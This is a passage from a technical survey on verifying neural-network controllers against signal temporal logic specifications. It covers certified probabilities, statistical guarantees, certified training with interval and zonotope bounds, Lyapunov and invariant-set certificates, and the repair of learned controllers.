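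Some of the published probabilities also look unreliable. An exact value of $9.1\times10^{-6}$ implies about 91 violations in ten million random samples, but the sampling estimate that Tran and colleagues report, $4\times10^{-7}$, corresponds to 4, and that gap is too large to be due to chance. The exact value is a sum over 80,621 pieces with an average probability of about $10^{-10}$, so small errors in numerical integration may have added up. On another network, the exact value was 0.98657, which is outside the bounds of 0.98497 and 0.98531 computed with discarding. The star sets may be correct in both cases, but the probabilities are guaranteed only if the numerical integration is too.

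StarV handles much larger problems when the system is linear and contains no network. Tran and colleagues checked timed requirements on nine such systems with up to 10,000 dimensions. With a network in the loop, ProbStarTL requires a linear discrete-time plant and piecewise-linear activation functions, which rules out most of the competition benchmarks. The result also depends on the distribution the user assumes for the starting state.

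### Time between the samples

Both methods check the formula only at the sampling instants. If the plant is linear and the control stays constant between readings, the discrete model can give the exact state at those instants, but it does not describe the state between them. An "eventually" that holds at a sampled instant also holds in continuous time, but an "always" that holds at every sample may fail between samples. If a predicate changes by at most $v$ per second and the samples are $T$ seconds apart, it can fall below the smaller of its two neighbouring samples by up to $vT/2$. In the parking example, if the clearance changes by at most 2 metres per second and the samples are 0.25 seconds apart, the possible drop is 0.25 metres, so a margin of half a metre at every sample would be enough. Hashemi and colleagues say that standard error analysis can cover these gaps, but they do not carry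 it out.

A nonlinear plant adds a second gap if the user replaces its equations with a network trained on data, because the proof then covers only the trained model. Extending the proof to the real system requires a bound $\varepsilon$ on the model's one-step error that holds for every state and input that can occur. Low error on test data does not establish such a bound. As with a network that imitates a safety filter, the total error stays small over a long horizon only if the loop is stable.

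Hashemi and colleagues chose network models partly because some systems have no usable equations, so any verifier for them has to work with a fitted model. Where equations exist, they suggest keeping them and combining the formula's network with a closed-loop tool such as POLAR, but they leave this to future work. Lip-Verify needs only simulations and a Lipschitz constant, so it can in principle use the equations directly, though their experiments with it cover linear and network plants.

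## A car driven by a neural network: a certified probability of success

With a network in the loop, ProbStarTL needs a linear plant in discrete time. In a 2026 conference talk, Besset and colleagues certified a probability for a nonlinear car in continuous time, with a neural network driving. The car's response to steering and throttle commands is uncertain, and Gaussian distributions describe the uncertainty. The requirement concerns two regions, $v$ and $w$:

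$$G_{[0,6.7]}\big(v \Rightarrow F_{[3.5,4.5]}\,w\big)\ \wedge\ F_{[5.2,5.7]}\,v.$$

Whenever the car is in $v$ during the first 6.7 seconds, it must be in $w$ at some moment between 3.5 and 4.5 seconds later. It must also be in $v$ at some moment between 5.2 and 5.7 seconds. Without this second requirement, a car that never entered $v$ would satisfy the formula. The formula's horizon is $6.7+4.5=11.2$ seconds.

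Simulations with random parameters put the probability of success at about 0.98. The certificate guarantees at least 0.853.

Besset and colleagues don't give the network's size or say how they enclose its output, and no paper on this example seems to have appeared. The talk's abstract, in Universität Oldenburg's *Workshop ECC 2026* (2026), mentions practical computation times but gives no figures. Readers therefore can't tell how much precision the method loses because of the network, or how it would compare with the competition tools.

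### From a set of parameters to a probability

Let $p$ be the car's uncertain parameters, which are drawn at random before the car starts and then stay constant. Let $P_\varphi$ be the set of values of $p$ for which the car meets the requirement.

The checker takes a set $S$ of parameter values, computes one tube that contains the paths for all of them, and evaluates the formula on it with the truth values 1, 0 and $[0,1]$. If the result is 1, every value in $S$ leads to success. So $S$ lies inside $P_\varphi$, and

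$$\Pr(\text{success})=\Pr(p\in P_\varphi)\ \ge\ \Pr(p\in S).$$

If a certified set has probability 0.853, the car therefore succeeds with probability at least 0.853. This argument works for any distribution of $p$ and doesn't require the distribution of the car's later states, which is hard to compute for a nonlinear system. Similarly, if the result for $S$ is 0, the car fails with probability at least $\Pr(p\in S)$.

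Gaussian parameters have no upper or lower limit, so no bounded set has probability 1. If there are two independent parameters and $S$ extends the same number of standard deviations either side of the mean in both, a probability of 0.853 corresponds to 1.77 standard deviations.

The probability of $S$ also has to be rigorous. *Confidence-based Contractor, Propagation and Potential Clouds for Differential Equations* (Alexandre dit Sandretto, 2021) cuts the area under the density curve into slices and bounds each with interval arithmetic. For two standard deviations on either side of the mean, this gives a probability between 0.948 and 0.961 with 100 slices, and between 0.9538 and 0.9551 with 1,000. To find an interval with a chosen probability, the program adjusts a guess until the computed probability range contains the target. For a target of 95%, it stops at 1.95 standard deviations, where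 the true probability is 0.949. A strict certificate should therefore use the lower end of the range, not the target.

The bound does not cover a steering response that fluctuates randomly during the drive. For such disturbances in discrete-time systems, *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) shrinks the region of each predicate by a margin that depends on the required probability, then checks whether the system would satisfy the stricter formula without the random disturbances.

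### The gap between 0.853 and 0.98

The certificate allows a failure rate of up to 14.7%, while the rate estimated from simulation is about 2%. Sampling error is unlikely to explain much of this gap. With 1,000 runs, for example, the standard error would be only 0.4 percentage points. The certified set must therefore omit many parameter values for which the car succeeds.

The shape of the set is one possible reason. The 0.853 comes from a single set centred on the mean, so the set cannot extend further on the harmless side than on the dangerous one. The table shows how much this can lower the certified probability, using two independent Gaussian parameters measured in standard deviations from their means. In each row, the parameter values that lead to success have a total probability of 0.98. The last column gives the most probable centred rectangle that contains only successes.

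| Parameters that succeed | Best centred rectangle |
|---|---|
| First parameter between −2.33 and 2.33 | 0.98 |
| First parameter below 2.05 | 0.96 |
| Distance of the pair from the mean below 2.80 | 0.91 |
| Sum of the two parameters below 2.90 | 0.73 |

Even with exact enclosures, using one centred rectangle could therefore explain none of the gap or all of it.

Loose enclosures could also explain all of it. For the first row, suppose that the car's deviation from its planned path is proportional to the parameter, and that the tube is 1.6 times as wide as it should be. The proof then succeeds only up to $2.33/1.6=1.45$ standard deviations, and the parameter falls within that range with probability 0.853.

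The bounds probably loosen somewhat over 11.2 seconds, even if DynIbex represents its sets as zonotopes. Alexandre dit Sandretto (2025), in *Set-based methods for property verification and control synthesis*, describes zonotopes as computationally demanding but robust to wrapping. Differences in timing can be a bigger problem, as they were for the points moving along a line, because a car that responds strongly to the throttle may leave $w$ before a sluggish one arrives.

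Besset and colleagues do not report how much each cause contributes. Simulation could help separate them. If a slightly larger centred rectangle contains parameters that fail, no tighter tube could certify it; otherwise, the tube or the timing prevents certification.

Covering the parameter space with several certified sets reduces all of these losses. If the sets don't overlap, their probabilities add up, and if together they fill $P_\varphi$, the bound is exact. In the last row of the table, an off-centre rectangle that extends far into the harmless side and stops at 1.45 in both parameters has a probability of 0.86. Adding two rectangles, each with one parameter between 1.45 and 2.30 and the other below 0.6, raises the total to 0.95. Smaller sets also have tighter tubes, and each set can have its own time for reaching $w$.

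But each set needs its own tube, so a fine grid of sets is practical only when there are few parameters. According to the abstract, the method does much better than approximations based on individual clauses, but Besset and colleagues don't report a bound for the car that uses several sets.

### The smallest groups of time steps

To choose $S$, the program starts with a large set of parameters and finds the boxes in its tube that leave the verdict uncertain. The markers from the group's earlier work list these boxes, but resolving only some of them may be enough to settle the verdict. In their September 2026 paper on corrective control, Besset and colleagues find the smallest sets of boxes that suffice.

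They start from a nominal path, computed for the mean parameters, that satisfies the formula. Each doubtful predicate gets an expected value, which is its truth value on that path. When the program evaluates "or" and both sides are in doubt, there are three cases:

- If both sides are expected to be true, settling either one is enough.
- If one is expected to be true and the other false, only the true one matters.
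- If both are expected to be false, both have to be settled.

"And" follows the same rules with true and false exchanged, and "not" flips the expected value. The method handles "always" and "eventually" nested to any depth, but not general "until" formulas.

Suppose a car must always avoid an obstacle and must reach a target region at some time. Boxes 3 and 4 touch the edge of the obstacle, and boxes 8 and 9 lie across the edge of the target. The older markers list all four boxes. The new rules give two alternatives, $\{3,4,8\}$ and $\{3,4,9\}$, because the car has to avoid the obstacle in both boxes 3 and 4 but needs to be in the target only once.

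For the neural-driven car, the program uses such groups to shrink the parameter set. As in Kochdumper and Bak's verifier, a condition such as "box 3 lies outside the obstacle" becomes a linear inequality, here on the parameters. The program then searches for the group that leaves the parameter set with the highest probability.

Tracking the logic is much faster than searching through combinations of boxes. For a formula with 13 groups and no nested time operators, tracking took about 1 millisecond, while the search took 38 seconds. For a nested formula with 208 groups, tracking again took about 1 millisecond, but the search did not finish within a minute.

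### Correcting the commands by linear programming

The September paper changes the commands so that a set of parameters with a chosen probability succeeds, rather than accepting a smaller set. It divides the drive into intervals and gives each command in each interval an adjustable factor between −1 and 1. These factors stay in the zonotopes as the solver computes the tube, so the program can track how far each factor moves the centre of every later set.

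Suppose that, along one axis, the target lies between 10 and 12 metres and the set at the critical step is centred at 10.3. Uncertain parameters and approximation errors extend the set by 0.7 metres either way, so it covers $[9.6,\,11.0]$ and lies partly outside the target. The set fits only if its centre lies in $[10.7,\,11.3]$, so the commands have to move the centre by at least 0.4 metres. A linear program finds the smallest total correction that meets all such conditions at once.

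A correction could also break a part of the formula that was not in doubt, for example by pushing the car into another obstacle. The program therefore marks all the other predicates as doubtful and runs the tracking again to find which still have to hold. This increases the number of predicate conditions it tracks from 40–55 to nearly 700.

The test vehicle follows planned commands with ordinary feedback and has no neural network. Its throttle and steering gains are uncertain. Over 15 seconds, it must visit two waypoints in set time windows, avoid two obstacles, reach a goal 3 to 4 seconds after being at the second waypoint, and finally stay there for 1 second. Each of the 15 command intervals has two adjustable factors, for a total of 30.

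In the first scenario, the gains lie within fixed ranges and the uncorrected tube touches the second obstacle. The corrected vehicle slows down before the second waypoint and then accelerates towards the goal, and its tube proves that it satisfies the formula. The other two scenarios use Gaussian uncertainty. In one of them, Besset and colleagues tried 84 parameter sets, each with a probability of 0.95, that divided the uncertainty differently between the parameters. The total size of the correction ranged from 1.5 to 2. The program can save time by considering only the most promising group of boxes, but this raised the average correction from 1.7 to 2.2.

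| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Computing the reachable tube | 5–10 s |
| Finding the groups of boxes | about 1 ms |
| Finding the other conditions that must hold | 21–26 ms |
| Solving the linear program for one group | 27–28 ms |

Computing the tube takes almost all of the computation time. If the program did this during the drive, a third to two-thirds of the 15-second manoeuvre would be over before the correction was ready. With a neural controller, the tube would also have to account for how the network reacts to each correction.

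The proof is valid only if the factors stay between −1 and 1, because the solver computed the approximation errors for that range. Wider command limits allow larger corrections but also increase those errors. If the linear program has no solution, the cause may therefore be a loose enclosure rather than an impossible task. The program can adjust the limits and recompute the tube, but this is not guaranteed to converge, and the vehicle may have to replan or stop.

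### Guarantees from sampled runs

Statistical methods don't have to enclose the network, because they need only runs of the complete system. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, use them to predict during a run whether it will meet its specification. A recurrent neural network extrapolates the path so far, and the monitor computes the robustness of the predicted path. Conformal prediction then bounds how much too optimistic this number may be:

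1. For each of $K$ calibration runs, subtract the true robustness from the predicted robustness.
2. Sort the results and let $C$ be the one at position $\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$, where $\delta$ is the permitted error rate.
3. Predict success for a new run if its predicted robustness is greater than $C$.

With 200 calibration runs and $\delta=0.05$, $C$ is the 191st smallest result. A new run's result is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking, so the probability that it is at most $C$ is at least $191/201\approx0.95$.

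Lindemann and colleagues applied this to two neural lane-keeping controllers in CARLA, a driving simulator. One of their formulas is nested. It requires that, after the first 10 seconds, whenever the car strays 1.25 or more from the centre of the lane, it must begin, within 5 seconds, a 5-second stretch of staying closer than that. For a simpler formula that only limits the distance to 2.25, the prediction error was at most $C$ in 95 of 100 test runs with each controller, in line with the intended 95%.

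The error rate is measured over all runs, not just those for which the monitor predicts success. If the monitor predicts success for half of all runs, up to 10% of those could fail without exceeding the 5% limit. The probability is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set may give a higher error rate.

The same paper has an indirect version that puts a ball around the predicted state at each time step and evaluates the formula on the worst states in the balls, much as interval robustness does with boxes. This shows which part of the formula is at risk, but the method must divide the permitted error among the steps. For 200 steps and a total of 5%, each step gets 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs instead of 19.

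The *pacSTL* method builds a tube from sampled runs and evaluates interval robustness on it. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that with confidence $1-\beta$, at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of all runs stay in the tube. In a quadrotor test with a conventional controller, 1,500 runs determined the shape of the tube and another 1,500 tested it. The robustness interval was $[0.035,\,0.131]$ with $\varepsilon=0.091$ and $\beta=10^{-9}$, so at least 90.9% of runs meet the specification, apart from a one-in-a-billion chance that the test runs were unrepresentative.

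Here, too, the tube makes the bound pessimistic, because a run that leaves it may still meet the specification. Bounding the robustness directly from the same number of runs gave $\varepsilon=0.022$, or a success probability of at least 97.8%. All of 150,000 further runs had a robustness inside the pacSTL interval. But the tube can be reused for a new formula without new runs. Evaluating a formula this way took 0.4 seconds, compared with 6.6 seconds for the direct method, which spent most of that time generating runs.

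| | Certified parameter set | Conformal prediction | pacSTL with sampled sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it guarantees | The probability of success is at least that of the set | The robustness bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, averaged over calibration sets | With confidence $1-\beta$, at least $1-\varepsilon$ of runs have a robustness in the interval |
| What it needs | Equations for the car, an enclosure of the network, and the distribution of the parameters | Independent runs from the distribution met in use | Independent runs from the distribution met in use |
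| Uncertainty during a run | Constant random parameters | Any, if the runs include it | Any, if the runs include it |
| Times between samples | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Sampling would probably give a tighter bound on the neural-driven car's probability of success. If 1,470 of 1,500 independent simulations succeeded, a standard binomial bound would guarantee a probability of at least 0.947 at pacSTL's confidence level, well above 0.853. Unlike a validated tube, this bound would depend on the simulator's numerical accuracy.

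A certified set also identifies safe parameter values. If the manufacturer measures one car's steering and throttle response and both lie inside the set, the proof applies to that car with certainty, to the extent that the model is right. The set also remains valid if the assumed distribution is wrong. If the standard deviations were 20% larger than assumed, the probability that the parameters lie in a set that extends equally far in both would fall from 0.853 to 0.74. We could calculate this without computing a new tube.

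## Training controllers so that their enclosures stay tight

In the ARCH-COMP navigation task, CORA verified the robustly trained controller about 180 times as fast as the one with standard training. Certified training aims for this kind of gain by computing an enclosure during training and adjusting the weights until the enclosure is small or meets a requirement.

### Differentiating through a bound

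Ordinary training computes a loss at individual states and uses its derivatives to adjust the weights. The same method works for enclosures because their bounds are computed from matrix products, absolute values, minima and maxima, which are differentiable almost everywhere. Software can therefore calculate how changing each weight moves the ends of an interval.

Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to a common reinforcement learning method with two networks. The actor chooses commands, and the critic estimates the future reward $Q$ of a command. Instead of a single state $s$, the actor receives a box of half-width ε around it. Zonotope arithmetic encloses the resulting commands in a set with centre $c$ and a width $d_j$ for each command $j$. In the simpler of their two versions, training the actor amounts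 to minimising

$$L=-Q(s,c)+\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\sum_j \ln d_j .$$

The first term rewards good control at the centre of the set, and the second penalises the set's width. In the experiments η and ε were both 0.1, so halving the width of one command counted as much as gaining $\ln 2\approx0.69$ units of predicted reward, however narrow the set already was. On its own, the penalty would favour a controller that ignores the state.

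A width penalty discourages different weights depending on how the program computes the width. Suppose a controller computes $u=-2x$ as $qx-px$, with $p=3$ and $q=1$, using two linear hidden units. For $x$ in $[-0.1,0.1]$, interval bound propagation gives a width of $0.2(p+q)=0.8$, twice the true width. Penalizing this width pushes both weights towards zero, while the control objective keeps $p-q$ near 2. Training can therefore settle at $p=2$ and $q=0$, which halves the computed width without changing the control.

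A zonotope accounts for the cancellation and gives the true width, $0.2(p-q)=0.4$. Penalizing this width leaves the redundant weights alone and makes the controller less sensitive to the state. The penalty also discourages ReLUs whose input range includes zero, because each adds an error term to the zonotope.

### Set-based reinforcement learning

Wendl and colleagues trained actors with hidden layers of 64 and 32 ReLUs on a navigation task, an inverted pendulum, and quadrotors moving in one and two dimensions, with five random seeds each. They compared these actors with others trained in the ordinary way or with several kinds of adversarial training, which perturbs individual states to make the controller fail. For each controller, CORA computed a tube under bounded errors in the observed state, and from it a guaranteed lower bound on the total reward, which drops if the controller is fragile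 or the tube is loose.

The set-trained controllers could be verified for observation errors up to 9 times as large. Adversarial training helped against the attacks used in training, but its guaranteed reward was no better than that of ordinary training. On the navigation task, as in the competition, CROWN-Reach was faster on the set-trained controller and JuliaReach could verify only that one. NNV could also verify only that one, in 1,903 seconds. The benefit therefore isn't limited to the zonotope arithmetic used in training.

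Training took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as ordinary training on three of the tasks. A second version, which also propagates sets through the critic, took 4 to 5 times as long. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, even the simpler version took almost 8 times as long, and no available tool could verify the resulting controller.

### Which set to shrink

The penalty in this method covers one pass through the actor rather than the closed loop, so it can narrow the set of commands without narrowing the set of states. For example, suppose the earlier plant, whose next state is $1.1x+0.1u$, has a controller $u=-kx$. The width of the command is proportional to $k$, so the penalty is smallest at $k=0$, where the state grows by 10% at every step. Only the reward term keeps the feedback strong enough to prevent this growth.

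Penalising the width of the next state's enclosure does not help if the state and the command are in separate boxes. The radius then grows by a factor of $1.1+0.1k$, so gradient descent still pushes $k$ towards 0. If the enclosure keeps the link between state and command, the factor is $|1.1-0.1k|$, which falls as $k$ rises to 11, so the penalty pushes $k$ towards 11 instead.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* trains on closed-loop enclosures that keep this link. Its Taylor models contain only linear terms and a limited kind of quadratic term, so their arrays have a fixed size, which suits graphics processors. The training loss is the usual tracking or prediction loss plus a penalty for large reachable sets, and training gradually moves to longer horizons and larger disturbances. The experiments include systems with up to 72 dimensions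 and a real robot pushing a T-shaped object.

### Invariant polytopes

A controller can also be trained to keep the state inside a chosen set forever. In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024) use the embedding system from the vehicle experiments to bound the velocity of each face of a box. If no lower face can move down and no upper face can move up, no trajectory that starts in the box can leave it. One evaluation of these bounds proves this for all time, so no error accumulates from step to step.

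Boxes are too restrictive for many mechanical systems. If $x_1$ is a position and $x_2$ its velocity, then the position is increasing at the corner $(1,1)$ of the box $[-1,1]^2$, so the state leaves the box whatever force the controller applies. Adding the condition $-1\le x_1+x_2\le1$ cuts off that corner and leaves a hexagon. The face $x_1=1$ then contains only states with $x_2\le0$, so none moves outward. With the force $u=-2x_1-3x_2$, the sum $x_1+x_2$ changes at a rate of exactly $-2$ on the face $x_1+x_2=1$. The method's upper bound on this rate is $-\tfrac43$, which is loose but still negative.

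Let $\overline E_i$ and $\underline E_i$ be the bounds on the speeds of the upper and lower faces. The training loss is

$$L=L_{\text{data}}+\lambda\sum_i\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}(\overline E_i+\epsilon)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-\underline E_i+\epsilon)\Big],$$

where $L_{\text{data}}$ measures ordinary performance and $\epsilon$ is a small margin. This loss discourages weights that let a face move outward, rather than large weights in general. For $\dot x=x+u$ with $u=-kx$ on $[-1,1]$, each term is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-k+\epsilon)$. It pushes $k$ up to $1+\epsilon$ and then vanishes, leaving the rest of training to improve performance.

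In the first experiment, a network learned to imitate a linear controller for a segway with three state variables and 11 physical parameters that could each be off by 2%. Training took 11 seconds after 139 seconds of compilation. The comparison method, from *FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022), took 2,758 seconds but certified a region with 104 times the volume, or about 4.7 times the width in each direction. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect the difference arises because their polytope's shape is fixed in advance, whereas the other method adapts its region during training.

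The second experiment trained one network, shared by all the vehicles in a platoon, under disturbances of up to 10% in acceleration. Training took 7 seconds for 4 vehicles and 17 minutes for 28 vehicles (56 state variables). The experiment shows how the certificate scales, but it does not show how well the vehicles drive, because the loss contained no performance term.

### Lyapunov certificates

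A Lyapunov function $V$ can prove that the state stays in a region and converges to a target. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train $V$ and the controller together, using a fast gradient search to find states that violate the Lyapunov conditions. They also penalise the absolute value of every weight to make verification easier. They run the verifier, α,β-CROWN, only after training.

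Their formulation requires $V$ to decrease only inside the region being certified, $V(x)<\rho$, and requires the next state to stay inside a surrounding box. Earlier methods required $V$ to decrease throughout the box, then certified only the largest level set of $V$ that fitted inside it. If each step multiplies a two-dimensional state by 0.9 and $V$ is the squared distance from the target, the earlier methods certify a disc inside a square box, while the new formulation certifies the whole square.

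*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* keeps these conditions but trains on bounds instead of individual counterexamples. The method, CT-BaB, divides the box of states into smaller boxes and computes an upper bound on the worst violation in each. The loss penalises every bound that is not safely below zero. After each pass through the data, the program halves the boxes it has not yet verified, choosing the split that lowers the loss most. A separate term rewards a large region, because training could otherwise meet the conditions by shrinking it almost to nothing.

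Each table cell gives the result for Yang and colleagues' method, then the result for CT-BaB. The table gives the verified region as a share of the volume of CT-BaB's box. "Output" means the controller receives only sensor readings and has to estimate the state.

| System | Variables | Verified region | Verification time | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 42% / 88% | 33 s / 1.8 s | 8.4 min / 1.7 min |
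| Path tracking | 2 | 51% / 58% | 39 s / 3.0 s | 12.4 min / 3.3 min |
| Pendulum, output | 4 | 27% / 52% | 94 s / 5.3 s | 7.3 min / 11.8 min |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 0.06% / 1.0% | 1.1 h / 49 s | 8.1 min / 1.5 h |
| Quadrotor, output | 8 | 0.0007% / 0.11% | 8.9 h / 0.8 h | 7.5 min / 2.0 h |

For the last system, CT-BaB's region has 164 times the volume, or about 1.9 times the width per variable. Total computing time fell from 9 to 2.8 hours. For the quadrotor with full state information, it rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours because the longer training outweighed the faster verification.

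Some of the reduction in verification time comes from reusing the boxes found in training. Without them, verifying the fully observed quadrotor took 144 seconds instead of 49, still far below 1.1 hours. The output version did not finish within 12 hours. The two methods also encourage large regions in different ways, so certified bounds may not account for all of the increase in volume.

Even with training on bounds, the work of verification still grows exponentially with the number of variables. The controllers have only 8 neurons per hidden layer, yet verifying the output quadrotor required α,β-CROWN to examine 2.7 billion boxes. The proofs also apply only to discrete-time models, with steps of 0.01 or 0.05 seconds, and do not cover the motion between steps.

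### Does tightness cost performance?

A controller trained to have small enclosures may become too cautious. Wendl and colleagues found this even with a small controller: their one-dimensional quadrotor flew more slowly and reached its goal later than it did under an ordinarily trained controller. Raising η, which the user can adjust, reduced the guaranteed reward slightly when there were no observation errors but increased it when the errors were large. Penalising the critic's output set as well recovered some of the lost performance at small errors.

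Part of this drop in performance comes from the form of the penalty, because a logarithm keeps rewarding narrower sets after the requirement is provable. The losses for polytopes and Lyapunov functions stop doing so once the bounds pass with a small margin, so they should interfere less with performance. The experiments offer little direct evidence of this, because they mainly compare the size of the certified region and the computing time rather than how quickly or efficiently the controllers reach their targets.

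Cancellation also restricts a controller less than an image classifier. In a two-layer linear network with $n$ inputs, $m$ outputs and no zero weights, Mao and colleagues' sign condition for exact interval bounds leaves free $n+m-1$ of the $nm$ signs in the product of the weight matrices. With one output, such as a steering angle, all the signs are free, so any linear control law with nonzero coefficients can be written as a two-layer network with exact interval bounds.

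Enclosures are harder to keep tight when the controller has to make sharp decisions. If a car can pass an obstacle on either side, a box of states that straddles the dividing line has a wide range of correct steering commands, and no reformulation of the network can narrow that range. Penalising enclosure size during training would probably favour either a controller that always passes on the same side or one with a gentler transition between the two, which could steer the car towards the obstacle.

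### When looser bounds train better

For image classifiers, training with plain interval bounds sometimes produces higher certified accuracy than training with tighter linear bounds. The usual explanation is that tighter bounds depend on the weights in a more complicated way and can jump when a ReLU changes status, so their gradients are less useful for training. Interval bounds vary more simply with the weights, and the network can adapt to them by removing cancellations, as the controller with $p=3$ and $q=1$ did.

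That adaptation works only for looseness inside the network. When separate boxes lose the dependence between controller and plant, no choice of weights removes the resulting looseness. In the loop with factor $1.1+0.1k$, the enclosure grows even at the best value of $k$. Training with a looser closed-loop bound can therefore fail on a controller that a tighter bound would easily certify.

The experiments are consistent with this distinction but do not test it directly. CT-BaB uses interval bounds for the hidden layers and CROWN for the whole condition, including the plant, and splits boxes to tighten the result. Harapanahalli and Coogan let training adjust how their method represents the dynamics outside the set of possible states. This changes the bounds but not the real system, and they found it crucial in practice. A direct test would train the same controller with looser and tighter bounds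 and compare the certified regions.

### Training for timed requirements

A Lyapunov certificate already implies a simple timed requirement. If each step reduces $V$ by at least 1%, $V$ falls to a hundredth of its starting value within 459 steps. With steps of 0.05 seconds, the state therefore enters a smaller region within 23 seconds and stays there at all later steps. The certificate does not cover a task with several stages, such as visiting one region and then another.

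Training for general STL formulas usually relies on samples. *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications (2025)* maximises the average robustness over simulated trajectories, minus a penalty for control effort. The average can be positive even when one trajectory violates the formula, as with robustness values of 1, 1 and −0.5, which average 0.5. Manganaris and colleagues survey learning from specifications and verifying learned controllers as two separate areas. Beaudin and colleagues connect them for parameter synthesis by using reachable sets to check the results against STL formulas.

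Interval robustness could be used to define a certified training loss. If its lower end is $\underline\rho$, the loss $\mathrm{ReLU}(\epsilon-\underline\rho)$ is zero once the formula is proved over the whole tube with margin ε. In the parking example with an uncertainty of 0.7 metres, $\underline\rho=-0.2$ comes only from the clearance at second 3, so the gradient would target only that moment until another became worse. A smooth approximation of the minimum would spread the correction over several moments, but the final proof would still use the exact formula.

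Other recent methods prove temporal properties with certificates instead of tubes. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes training certificates and controllers on samples, then using an SMT solver to prove that the certificate's conditions hold for the full model. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) deals with systems that have random disturbances, and in every control case study it trained a controller and a certificate for reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states, with a probability of at least 0.95.

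### A controller that is already finished

Retraining a controller that fails verification may change its behaviour everywhere and introduce new failures. ReachECO, the method in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026), changes only selected commands. It applies to controllers that divide the states into cells and give one fixed command in each. Because the command in each cell is known exactly, the verifier needs no bounds on a network's output.

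When the tube reaches an unsafe state, ReachECO searches for other commands that avoid it. If the car is already too close to brake, the method goes back a step and searches for commands that can be continued safely for one more step. It then combines the changes, resolves conflicts between them and repeats the verification. A successful repair is proved safe and leaves all other cells unchanged. Kresse and colleagues repaired controllers for cruise control, docking and a car. The search can end without a repair, possibly because the enclosures are too loose.

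For an ordinary network, the operator can instead use distillation, which trains a smaller copy on the original's commands, and include one of the certified losses in the training. The segway experiment used a similar method, with a linear controller as the teacher. If the copy replaces the original, a proof about the copy covers the controller in use, and the operator only has to check that performance is still acceptable.

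If the original network stays in use, the copy's proof applies to it only if the difference between their commands is bounded by some δ throughout the tube, as with the network that imitated a safety filter. The operator can then verify the copy with an added disturbance of ±δ, and the resulting tube also contains the original's trajectories. A network verifier can bound the difference by treating both networks as one, preferably with linear bounds that let their common behaviour cancel. This still requires bounds on the large original, but only for one pass at a time, not for the whole closed loop. Lin and colleagues cite a safety verification method based on this kind of guaranteed model reduction.

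If the original is too large even for that, the operator can run both networks and limit the original's command to within δ of the copy's. The proof with disturbance ±δ then covers the combined controller, however much the two networks' outputs differ. Simulation can show how often the limit changes a command, and therefore how much of the original's behaviour the combined controller keeps.
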